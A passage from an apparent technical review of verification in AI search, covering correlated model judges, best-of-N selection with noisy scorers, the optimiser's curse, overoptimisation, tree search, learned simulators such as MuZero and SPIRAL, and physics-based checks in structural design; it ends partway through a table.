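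### Judges that make the same mistakes

Replacing one weak verifier with a majority vote of several model judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because model judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. With independent errors, nine judges that each accept 20% of wrong answers would accept only about 2% by majority vote.

Iyengar analysed how eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote makes this worse when a wrong answer fools most judges, because a single judge would probably accept the answer but the vote almost certainly will.

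For example, suppose 60% of wrong answers each fool three-quarters of judges, while the rest each fool only 5%. One judge accepts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so it accepts 60% of wrong answers. If judges always agree on correct answers and accept 90% of them, the panel also accepts 90%. With 40% of candidates correct, the precision ceiling falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

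Under Iyengar's condition, adding judges to a panel lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one judgement to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%, in relative terms. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although the average ceiling and the measured success rate hardly moved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine judgements cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates per question.

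These verdicts come from a data set released in 2025, and newer judges probably accept fewer wrong answers. But a judge's average accuracy does not show whether its remaining errors are more independent.

A *majority vote*, in which the system submits the final answer that appears most often among the candidates, has a similar problem. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, coverage reached 98% with enough samples, but the success rate of a majority vote stayed near 43%. Drawing more samples makes it clearer which answer the model gives most often, but doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

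### Dividing a budget between candidates and checks

A system with a fixed computing budget has to decide how many candidates to draw, from which models, and how much to spend on checking each one. The success formula can guide these choices if someone has measured p, t and f. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, gets them from a small pilot:

1. Choose some problems with known answers, draw perhaps 32 candidates for each, and record which are correct and which the verifier accepts.
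2. Estimate from these records how much the problems vary in difficulty, how often the verifier makes each kind of error, and how far different models and judges fail on the same problems.
3. Calculate the expected success rate for every affordable combination of models, candidates and checks, and use the best one on new problems.

In each of Iyengar's settings, some version of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one answer from the large model, when three answers from a small model would have given a 36% success rate. With model judges, making almost no extra judgements was best on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. For the software patches, the best policy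 was to skip the check with one patch, use a lenient check with two, and become stricter from four onwards.

The forecasts behind these choices were often several points off. They still led to good decisions because most of the error came from the pilot problems being easier or harder than the new ones, which shifts the forecast for every option in the same direction. Ignoring correlations was a more serious source of error. A forecast that assumed two models fail independently predicted that adding a second model on MATH would raise success by 5 points, but the real gain was 1.6. Judges also tend to be more lenient on easier problems. A forecast that ignored this by using average error rates predicted a gain of 10 points from extra judgements on GPQA, about twice the real gain.

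Under this selection rule, sampling can also stop once the verifier accepts a candidate, with no pilot needed. Another accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct than the first, so further sampling cannot improve the expected result. On competition programming problems, stopping there used 5–25% less computation for about the same success rate, and using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised that rate by about half a percentage point.

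The pilot mainly requires ground truth for problems like the ones the system will face. When Iyengar used a small pilot of old software agents to predict the results of newer ones, every forecasting method failed badly. A software company can usually collect suitable examples from its own past bugs, but a litigator can't, because her past cases only show how the strategies she used turned out.

### Ranking with a noisy score

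Best-of-N has no pass mark, so the calculation is different. Let G be a candidate's true quality and P its score, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across candidates. Assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then

G = rP + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is random noise, unrelated to the score. The system picks the candidate with the highest P. This choice depends only on the scores, so Z still averages zero for the winner, and

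expected quality of the winner = r × expected highest score

A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 therefore delivers half the improvement that a perfect scorer would. In terms of candidates, the loss is much larger, because the expected highest score rises very slowly with N:

| Candidates | Expected highest score | Winner's expected quality at r = 0.5 | Candidates needed with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
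| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | about 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | about 12 |

Suppose candidates' scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r. At r = 0.9, picking the top-scoring of a hundred candidates gives about the same expected quality as picking the best of fifty with a perfect scorer. Starting from a hundred candidates and r = 0.5, improving the scorer to r = 0.9 raises the expected quality more than increasing the number of candidates to a thousand.

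Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this result and derive a rule of thumb from it. To match a perfect scorer choosing among N candidates, an imperfect scorer must choose among N^(1/r²), or N⁴ when r is 0.5. They warn against using the rule at ordinary scales, since it only holds as N becomes extremely large. For matching a perfect scorer with four candidates, the rule gives 256, while the exact calculation gives about 31. In their simulations with up to 16 candidates, the rule overstated the number needed by a factor of up to 24.

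The normal distribution is a strong assumption, and Reddy M and Karmakar found that it can overestimate or underestimate how well a scorer will do. In one experiment, the candidates were short programs in an artificial language with ten instructions, and the scorer predicted from surface features how many test cases each program would pass. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the actual results, but with 4,096 candidates it achieved only 32% of what a perfect scorer did. In another experiment, language models judged real Python programs by reading them. The correlation was only about 0.12, yet with 32 candidates the judge achieved 74% of what a perfect scorer did.

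This happens because a correlation describes all the candidates, while best-of-N uses only the top of the ranking. The language model judges gave many programs similar high scores, which made the correlation low, but the programs they ranked first were usually good. The scorer in the artificial language did reasonably well overall but badly at the top. Reddy M and Karmakar got much better predictions for the judges from a rank-based version of the law, with a typical error of 4%, but they tested it on only 21 problems. It did not fix the predictions for the artificial language.

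### The optimiser's curse

Even if a scorer is right on average, its score for the winning plan will usually be too high. Suppose a law firm is considering ten strategies, each worth $1 million. A partner estimates the value of each, and her errors average zero with a standard deviation of $200,000. The highest of her ten estimates will be about $1.31 million on average. The firm chooses that strategy, receives about $1 million, and concludes that the partner was too optimistic, although her estimates were unbiased. The shortfall comes from choosing the highest estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

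The standard correction is to move each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind, and to move less reliable estimates further. This can change which plan is chosen. Suppose strategies are worth $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000. The partner values an untested strategy at $1.5 million, with a typical error of $400,000, and a familiar one at $1.3 million, with a typical error of $100,000. The corrected values are $1.1 million and $1.24 million, so the familiar strategy is the better choice. Without the correction, a search over many plans will favour those whose estimates are least reliable.

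If every estimate is equally reliable, the correction shrinks them all in the same proportion and doesn't change their ranking. The firm gets a more realistic forecast but chooses the same strategy. Any other adjustment that preserves the order of the scores also leaves the choice unchanged. Reddy M and Karmakar adjusted a model judge's scores to match real test results on average, which reduced the overall error by 30% but could not improve the selection. It also made the worst cases worse, because the judge had scored most programs too low and the adjustment raised its scores, including those that were already too high.

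A search can find candidates that the scorer overrates through sampling alone, even when the generator isn't set up to fool it. For each problem, Reddy M and Karmakar picked the most overrated of 32 ordinary programs, and on average the judge had overrated it by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked a language model to write programs that would fool the judge, but these were mostly correct, and the judge underrated them by 0.21. That attempt is weak evidence of what a more capable adversary could do.

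### When more candidates make the result worse

In the normal model, more candidates always help a little, provided r is positive. A candidate with score P has expected quality rP, so a higher score means a better plan on average, however high the score. But in practice, quality can decline as the search gets larger. Leo Gao and colleagues showed this in experiments with a fixed reward model. As they optimised harder against it, its score kept rising, but the true quality peaked and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

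Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the pattern with four-instruction programs in an artificial language that has only six instructions. They scored programs either by running them or with a simple formula based on which instructions each program contained. When the search picked programs by running them, average quality rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When it used the formula, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048, although the formula's scores kept rising.

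The decline did not recur in a repeat of the experiment with the ten-instruction language. Quality levelled off at about 0.19 with a similar formula, and was still improving at 4,096 candidates with a better scorer. With the weaker model judge, performance relative to a perfect scorer fell from 84% with two candidates to 73% with 32 on MBPP, but the fall with the stronger judge was small enough to be chance. Overoptimisation is therefore a risk but not a certainty, and a better scorer may delay it beyond the largest search anyone wants to run.

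Quality can fall only if the plans with the very highest scores are worse than those with merely high scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe one way this can happen. They model the scores of correct and wrong answers as separate normal distributions. Correct answers have a higher mean score (μ_c > μ_w), but the scores of wrong answers have a larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c).

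With two candidates, the averages decide most comparisons and the scorer usually picks the right one. With thousands, the contest is between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the group with the larger spread eventually wins. Setting the two expressions equal gives the approximate number of candidates at which this happens:

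n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, the turning point is at about 7 candidates when σ_w is 1.5, about 260 when it is 1.3, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether a search fails almost immediately or works at any practical size. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores how rare correct answers are.

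Wrong answers plausibly have a wider spread of scores because there are many ways to be wrong, and some of them have features that raise the score. To find the turning point without knowing which answers are correct, Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treat the one with the higher average as the correct answers. The method can then stop the search early. It will mislead on any problem where wrong answers score higher on average, which is where a warning would be most useful.

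Ranking also has a ceiling. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the share of correct answers among the candidates with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all the candidates a verifier would accept. A score combined from many weak verifiers achieved 86–93% on MATH-500 when used for ranking, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, the same score achieved only about 43%, worse than asking a single judge.

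### Errors inside a tree search

Best-of-N uses the scorer only on finished plans. A tree search also uses it to decide which partial plans to extend, so an early error can steer the search away from every good plan. For example, a search might build a ten-step plan by keeping one option at each step and never going back. If the scorer picks a good option 90% of the time, the search gets through all ten steps 35% of the time. At 80%, that falls to 11%. Real tree searches can return to earlier branches, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

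Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how accurate a scorer has to be for tree search to help. They had a language model write database queries and small programs for school maths problems, and compared tree search with picking the best of several finished answers and with revising an answer repeatedly. To control the scorer's accuracy, they scored each candidate against the known answer, then reversed a fixed share of the scores at random.

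When the scorer's accuracy was 80% or below, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to beat them. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it had to complete each partial answer several times to score it.

Model judges at the time mostly fell short of 90% accuracy. Given one correct and one wrong answer, GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct one about 76% of the time for database queries and 94% for school maths. Current models would probably do much better. The 90% threshold may stay useful for longer as a rough guide, but it comes from tests on three data sets in which the judge's errors were random. A real judge tends to repeat its errors, so scoring a similar branch may produce the same wrong answer.

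Larger searches can also lose their advantage over independent sampling. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of beam search with that of the same number of complete solutions drawn independently. Beam search extends several partial solutions at once, scores them after each step and keeps only the best few. The table shows beam search's lead in percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems.

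| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, absent from the training data | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The scorer's guidance helps when only one solution is generated, but with 32, independent sampling finds correct solutions to many more problems, while beam search still discards partial solutions that would have led to the answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failed searches had produced promising partial solutions at some step and then dropped all of them. The losses were greatest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where the scorer was least reliable.

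Measuring coverage favours independent sampling because it ignores the step of picking one of the 32 solutions, which might require the same unreliable scorer. But if a good final check exists, such as a thorough test suite, generating complete plans and using that check to choose among them can be better than letting a weaker scorer remove plans early.

A larger search sometimes does worse for reasons other than errors in the scorer. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search in which each move was a sentence of reasoning and a trained model estimated the value of each position. When they more than doubled the number of words the search could generate, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 84.3% to 82.9% on the Game of 24.

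They then kept the same value model but changed how the search chose its first move. The original rule had concentrated its passes more and more on a few early favourites, then picked the move it had visited most. The new rule, *sequential halving*, divides each round's passes equally among the remaining options and drops the worse half after each round. With eight options and 24 passes, each option gets one pass, then the best four get two each, and the last two get four each. With this rule, accuracy at the largest budget was 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on the Game of 24, slightly higher than with smaller budgets.

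The language model, Llama 2 7B, was old and small, and the differences on the Game of 24 are close to the variation between runs. Even so, the GSM8K result shows that a search can make poor use of a usable scorer by relying too heavily on its early scores. When accuracy drops at a larger budget, a different search rule is worth trying before a better scorer.

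## Learned simulators: predicting outcomes instead of running plans

A chess program can try a move on an internal board and take it back, but a robot arm about to lift a full cup can't test the lift this way. Nobody has written exact rules for how the cup, the coffee and the table will behave, and a spill is hard to undo. One answer is to train a model to predict what each action would lead to, then search over its predictions. Researchers call such a model a *learned simulator* or *world model*.

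Planning with a learned simulator usually follows a loop:

1. The generator proposes several plans, such as 100 sequences of ten small arm movements.
2. The simulator predicts the state after the first movement of each plan, uses that prediction as the starting point for the second movement, and continues to the end.
3. A scorer rates the predicted final states, for example by how close the cup is to the shelf and whether it is upright.
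4. The robot carries out only the first movement of the best plan.
5. The robot observes where the cup really is, and the loop starts again from there.

In this example, the robot needs 1,000 predictions for each movement. A small neural network that takes a tenth of a millisecond per prediction would finish them in a tenth of a second. A language model that takes two seconds per prediction would need more than half an hour, unless many copies ran at once.

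### MuZero

The best-known success of this approach is MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced nearly all of AlphaZero's use of the rules with a neural network. The game still supplied the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions simulated during the search.

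The network has three parts. The first turns the recent board positions or screen images into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. Training only requires the rewards and values to match the observed results, and the move probabilities to match the search's choices, up to five moves ahead. The hidden state therefore doesn't have to describe the board, and a simulator of an Atari game can leave out scenery that doesn't affect the score.

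In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero searched with the exact rules. MuZero's search also still worked at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, longer searches helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 passes per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the simulators MuZero learned for Atari were less accurate.

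MuZero searched without the rules, but its training depended on a program that implemented them. That program ran every training game, returning each new position and the result. For the board games, training sampled about two billion positions in total from a store of the latest million games. For each Atari game, MuZero used 20 billion frames, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. A version designed to need less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. On a scale where a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 731%, compared with 2,041% for the full version.

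Playing so many games also helped correct the simulator. If it overrated a move, the search would tend to choose that move, MuZero would play it and do badly, and the result would become training data. A simulator trained once on a fixed set of records, such as past court cases, is not corrected this way.

### Language models as simulators

Language models may partly avoid the data problem, because their training text already contains many descriptions of what happens after people do things. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's current action. It covers seven kinds of environment, including web pages, phone apps and computer terminals. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a game-playing agent's model predicts the next state and reward in ordinary sentences. *Seer* (2026) has a narrower simulator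 that predicts only how a tool will respond to a single call from a research agent.

The simplest way to use such a simulator is to look one step ahead. A web agent lists a few possible actions, the simulator predicts the page each would lead to, and a scorer rates the predicted pages. According to *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), scoring the predicted page worked better than scoring the action alone in one such system, WMA. A likely reason is that the predicted page can show consequences that the action alone does not, for example that clicking "Continue" leads to a page that charges a credit card.

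People's behaviour is harder to predict, because the same message may have several plausible replies. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the trained model considers a range of replies a user might give, then predicts one. A planner given only that reply may have no plan for the others. Sampling several replies would help, but each would need its own branch of the search.

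Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, put a language model inside a full tree search. The same model plays three roles, with a different prompt for each. Suppose a user wants an outdoor lunch tomorrow if it is dry and an indoor one otherwise. One pass of the search might go like this:

1. The search follows the most promising branch to the end of a partial plan.
2. The *planner* proposes one more action, such as calling a weather tool.
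3. The *simulator* writes a plausible response from the tool, such as a forecast of rain.
4. The *critic* rates how well the action serves the user's goal.
5. The search adds the new action to the tree and uses its score to update every step on the path.

The score combines the critic's rating with a simple check that the action is valid:

score = α × validity + (1 − α) × critic's rating

Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5, so a valid action, which counts as 1, scores 0.8 if its rating is 0.6. They ran 50 passes per task. The simulator cannot look up tomorrow's weather, so it makes up a forecast. A made-up forecast of rain can show that the plan needs an indoor option, but the actual forecast must come from the real tool.

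The tests used two sets of tasks that require a sequence of calls to software tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two Llama models solved with the full system and with parts of it removed.

| System | Llama 3.3, daily-life tools | Llama 3.3, Hugging Face tools | Llama 4, daily-life tools | Llama 4, Hugging Face tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 94.9 | 92.5 | 58.0 | 76.4 |
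| Ordinary tree search, 50 passes | 86.3 | 89.4 | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| SPIRAL without the simulator | 92.9 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 55.3 |
| SPIRAL with the same reward for every step | 88.3 | 89.1 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| Full SPIRAL | 98.4 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 93.0 |

The full system did best in every column, but the simulator's contribution varied widely. Removing it lowered scores on the Hugging Face tasks by 28 and 38 percentage points, putting SPIRAL well below a single answer. On the daily-life tasks, scores fell by only about 5 points for Llama 3.3 and 2 for Llama 4, and the 2-point drop is within the variation between runs. Ordinary tree search did worse than a single answer in three of the four columns, so the extra computation alone does not explain SPIRAL's results.

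Zhang and colleagues also report that their method scored 83.6% with Llama 4 on the daily-life tasks, compared with 67.4% for LATS, an earlier tree-search method. For that comparison, they applied each method only to tasks where a single answer had failed, and a real user would not know which tasks those were.

### How accurate the predictions are, and whether agents use them well

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, predicts the effects of actions. A second model judged its predictions for 1,200 situations and actions from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Qwen2.5-7B was right 46% of the time, and 57% after training on real outcomes. In ScienceWorld, a game about simple experiments, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 37% to 72%.

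The trained model also completed more chores. To test whether better predictions were the reason, Che and colleagues trained other copies on outcomes from unrelated situations, or with rewards decided by a coin flip.

| Training in ALFWorld | Correct predictions | Chores completed in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| Real outcomes | 57% | 37% |
| Outcomes from other situations | 27% | 35% |
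| Coin-flip rewards | 53% | 30% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than accurate prediction. All the trained copies compared more actions before choosing and repeated themselves much less. One copy trained on the wrong outcomes predicted that a microwave would not heat an apple, tried it anyway, and succeeded. In a harder version without a list of allowed actions, the copy trained on real outcomes completed 9% of chores, compared with 14–15% for the other two.

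These agents did not search over their predictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of lookahead. It does mean that an agent's improvement after prediction training is only weak evidence that it predicts well.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models (models that take both images and text) a simulator that predicted outcomes perfectly because it was an exact copy of the environment. Each model could choose when to use it during four tasks involving games, navigation and robot manipulation.

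Average success fell for six of the nine models. It rose from 47% to 48% for GPT-5 and from 41% to 43% for GPT-5-mini, and did not change for the smallest Qwen model. Llama 4 Maverick's fell the most, from 35% to 27%, although it used the simulator in nearly every task. Many models got stuck in loops of planning and replanning, or misread what the simulator returned. Requiring models to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

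GPT-5 did gain in one game, which involves crossing a frozen lake without falling in. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. Newer models may also use simulators better. But even an accurate simulator helps little if the agent doesn't use it to compare alternatives. Qian and colleagues found that agents often simulated a single guess to confirm it, and they recommend simulating several. A search program such as SPIRAL's simulates several options automatically, because the program selects which branches to explore.

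### Errors that compound

In a plan with many steps, each prediction starts from the result of the previous one. If each prediction is correct with probability p, errors are independent, and one error makes all later predictions wrong, then the probability that all k predictions are correct is p^k.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
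| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

At the 57% that Qwen2.5-7B reached in ALFWorld, only 6% of five-step predictions would be entirely correct.

Real errors can be more or less harmful than this. After one mistake, the simulator predicts from a state that isn't real and may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. But many errors don't matter. A simulator that gets the colour of the cup wrong can still predict whether it will fall, and an error that affects every plan equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

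### Plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes

A search can overoptimise against a simulator too, by choosing plans that look good only because the predictions are wrong.

Suppose the robot considers 1,000 ways to move the cup. Of these, 990 resemble its training data, and the simulator correctly predicts that the best of them will work 90% of the time. The other ten involve throwing the cup, which never works. The training data contains no throws, so suppose the simulator predicts a random success rate between 0 and 100% for each one. The chance that at least one throw gets a prediction above 90% is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The robot will therefore throw the cup about two times in three, even though only 1% of its candidate plans are throws. With a hundred throws among the candidates, it would almost certainly throw it.

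Errors in a simulator's output can also make the scorer less accurate. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes a test of one scorer on both recorded video and video generated by a learned simulator. The scorer was eight percentage points less accurate on the generated video, and the developers attributed the drop to visual errors introduced by the simulator. A scorer's accuracy on real outcomes may therefore overstate its accuracy on predicted ones.

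### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to limit prediction errors is to look fewer steps ahead. With 95% accuracy per step, a three-step prediction is entirely correct 86% of the time. But the search then misses later consequences, and the scorer has to evaluate an unfinished plan, which is often harder. Some systems adjust how far they look ahead. AHEAD, a robot system in Wan and colleagues' survey, samples five predictions and stops looking ahead when they diverge too much. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes a language agent called Imagine-then-Plan that also chooses how far ahead to plan.

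Replanning after every action, as in the loop above, prevents prediction errors from building up over the whole task. However, the robot must repeat the search for each action, so a twenty-step task with 1,000 predictions per step needs 20,000 predictions. Replanning also cannot reverse a harmful first action. Reachability-based trajectory design addresses this by considering only plans that end with the robot braking to a stop. It calculates beforehand every state the robot could reach while following each plan, allowing for control errors. If no new plan passes the safety check, the robot finishes its previous plan and stops. The allowance for errors is cautious, so the robot sometimes rejects safe plans.

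Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of simulators trained separately on the same task. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the search can mark the plan down:

adjusted score = average predicted score − λ × disagreement

A larger λ makes the search more cautious. Suppose plan A has a predicted score of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.3, and plan B has a predicted score of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.05. With λ = 1, plan A's penalized score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and plan B's is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the search chooses plan B. MOPO, a method for learning from fixed records, uses this kind of penalty. MOReL, a related method, treats state-action pairs as unknown if the simulators disagree about them.

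In the cup example, the chance that five independent random guesses for a given throw would all be above 90% is one in 100,000. But an ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and run, and simulators trained on the same recordings may share the same mistakes, as model judges often do. The penalty also lowers the scores of good plans that are unfamiliar, so a robot that always applies it may never collect the data that would make those plans familiar.

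A developer can also use *conformal prediction*, which measures the simulator's errors on recorded cases with known real outcomes and adds a safety margin large enough to cover 95% of them. The method's guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same pool as the recorded ones. Wan and colleagues point out that selecting cases by their scores changes the pool, so the margin may not cover the plans that a search selects.

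### Checking robot actions before they happen

Robotics has most of the difficulties that make learned simulators attractive. Real trials take time, a bad action can damage the hardware, and a camera may not show clearly whether a task succeeded. Wan and colleagues sort the available verifiers by the source of the judgement:

| Source of the judgement | Example | Cost per judgement | Main weakness |
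|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Comparing two recordings | High | Slow, and people can disagree |
| Written rules | Testing whether the cup's coordinates are on the shelf | Low once the positions are known | The rule or the measured positions may be wrong |
| A trained model | Rating a video of the attempt | Low | Errors on unfamiliar robots and scenes |
| The robot's own model | Measuring how uncertain its predictions are | Lowest | Measures familiarity more than success |

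The survey concludes that verifiers become less credible as they get faster and need fewer resources. Written rules are a partial exception. Inside a computer simulation, a program can read the exact position of every object, so a rule can be reliable and still need few resources. On a real robot, the same rule depends on positions estimated from camera images. Trained models don't need exact positions, but they make their own mistakes. The survey cites a model that classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

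The survey also finds that researchers have not yet measured how hard a robot can search for plans that score well with a learned verifier before the scores stop reflecting success. Every accuracy figure it collected came from behaviour that nobody had optimised to fool the verifier.

Small searches can still help. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, tested VERITAS, a system that scores a robot's candidate movements before the robot makes them. At the start of a task, a vision-language model draws a path for the gripper on an image of the scene. The robot's control model then proposes five short sequences of movements. VERITAS computes where each would take the gripper, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to the path. On the real robots, the system proposes and scores new sequences every eight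 steps, and scoring takes less than a millisecond.

Over 1,160 trials, this raised success rates by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots, with no further training. The gains were largest on the hardest simulated task, stacking blocks, possibly because the control model's proposals varied more when its uncertainty was high. In the simulated tests, success rates stopped improving beyond about eight candidates, while the computation needed to generate them kept rising.

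VERITAS avoids much of the compounding problem because it predicts only the gripper's motion, which is much easier to calculate than how the cup or the blocks will respond. The path substitutes for the rest of the simulation, so the gripper can follow it perfectly and still drop the object. The vision-language model also draws the path only once, and Zhang and Shah warn that it may fail if the scene changes quickly.

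## Engineering: simulations that score parts of a design

For many engineering questions, a simulation can score a plan before anyone carries it out. Engineers have long had equations for how steel bends and how current flows, and programs that solve them, so they seldom need to learn a simulator from data.

Engineers usually use *finite-element analysis* to check whether a metal bracket can carry a given load, such as 2,000 newtons. A program divides the bracket into a mesh of thousands of small blocks, works out how each block pushes and pulls on its neighbours, and reports the stress in each one. If the metal starts to deform permanently at 250 megapascals and the highest stress in the bracket is 100 megapascals, the bracket has a *safety factor* of 2.5. The test can be even clearer for a control system such as an autopilot. If the autopilot has a linear model, a program can compute numbers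 called eigenvalues from its equations, and the aircraft settles after any small disturbance if their real parts are all negative.

A simulation that tests whether a bracket can hold a load of 2,000 newtons doesn't test whether a factory can make the bracket, whether a mechanic can reach its bolts, or whether 2,000 newtons is the right load.

| What the engineer needs to know | Best available scorer | Cost per design |
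|---|---|---|
| Stress and bending in a simple part | Finite-element analysis | Seconds |
| Behaviour of a circuit or control system | Circuit or system simulation | Often seconds to minutes |
| Airflow around a vehicle, or metal bent far out of shape | Detailed simulation | Hours to days |
| Whether a factory can make it | Rules about shape, then a trial run | Small for the rules, large for the trial |
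| Whether mechanics can maintain it and suppliers will keep selling the parts | Experience with similar products | Years to find out |
| Whether the requirements are right | Judgement of users, clients and regulators | Sometimes known only in service |

Simulation can test only part of how a design handles rare loads. Building codes commonly use an earthquake strong enough that the chance of a stronger one is 1 in 475 in any year, or 10% over 50 years. A simulation can estimate what that earthquake would do to a building, but the earthquake's strength is a statistical estimate from a fairly short record, and more simulations of the building won't improve it.

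### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking that a design meets its specification, from *validation*, which is checking that the specification is the right one. A bracket designed to a 2,000-newton specification can pass verification and still break if the machine shakes and puts 5,000 newtons on it.

Verifying a simulation means checking that the program solves its equations accurately, and validating it means checking that the equations match reality. A finite-element program might solve the equations for a perfectly uniform metal to six decimal places, but those equations don't describe a real casting with a bubble in it.

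A verifier in a search only tests candidates against a specification that somebody else wrote. If the specification leaves out a requirement, the search can select candidates that score higher but do worse on that requirement.

### Using a physics check to repair designs

Even a fairly simple physics check helps a lot. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models designed parts for given loads and supports, aiming for a safety factor between 2 and 5. When a finite-element program checked each attempt and returned the results, 49 of 83 designs (59%) hit the target. When the models could only review pictures of the part, 6 of 27 did (22%). Without the physics check, at least half of each model's designs were too strong, which wastes material but is hard to see in a picture. A round of design and checking took about half a minute on average.

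A model can also use the size of a failure to decide how to fix it. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes the dimensions of a beam, truss or frame, and a program checks the result against building codes. A beam resting on two supports, for example, may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, which is 20 mm for a 5-metre beam. If the proposed beam sags by 24.2 mm, the program reports that this is 21% over the limit, and the system prompts the model to make the beam deeper or use a stronger grade of material. The stiffness of a solid rectangular beam grows with the cube of its depth, so 7% more depth is enough if the load stays the same. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

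Across 44 test cases, this raised the share of designs that met the code from 56.8% to 98.6% and reduced material use by about 5.8%. Switching between two language models did not detectably change compliance. Luo and colleagues also tested the solver on ten standard problems with known or independently computed answers, and required errors below 1% to 3%. Before each analysis, the system draws the structure and asks the user to confirm the supports and loads, because a language model may confuse a beam's span with its total length.

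The loop adjusts only dimensions, so it cannot fix a bad initial layout. If a building needs another wall, resizing its beams may not be enough. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, note that the earlier study had already identified this limit. In their system, an ordinary search program finds the thinnest columns that meet the building code. It assumes that thicker columns never make a design worse, so it can halve the range of sizes at each step and search 45 sizes in at most eight simulations. If even the thickest columns fail, a language model chooses a larger change, such as adding a wall.

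Jiang and colleagues then replaced the physics check with a model judge that was given the design and the code limits but no simulation results. The system accepted a design for 49% of the test buildings, but the design met the limits for only 21%, so 58% of the accepted designs were wrong. With a stronger judge, 57% were wrong. With the physics check, the system accepted a design for 78% of the buildings, and all of those designs met the limits.

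Designs that met the limits used in the search were still far from good buildings. The table shows how the designs made with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model did on checks that the search had not used.

| Check | Designs that passed |
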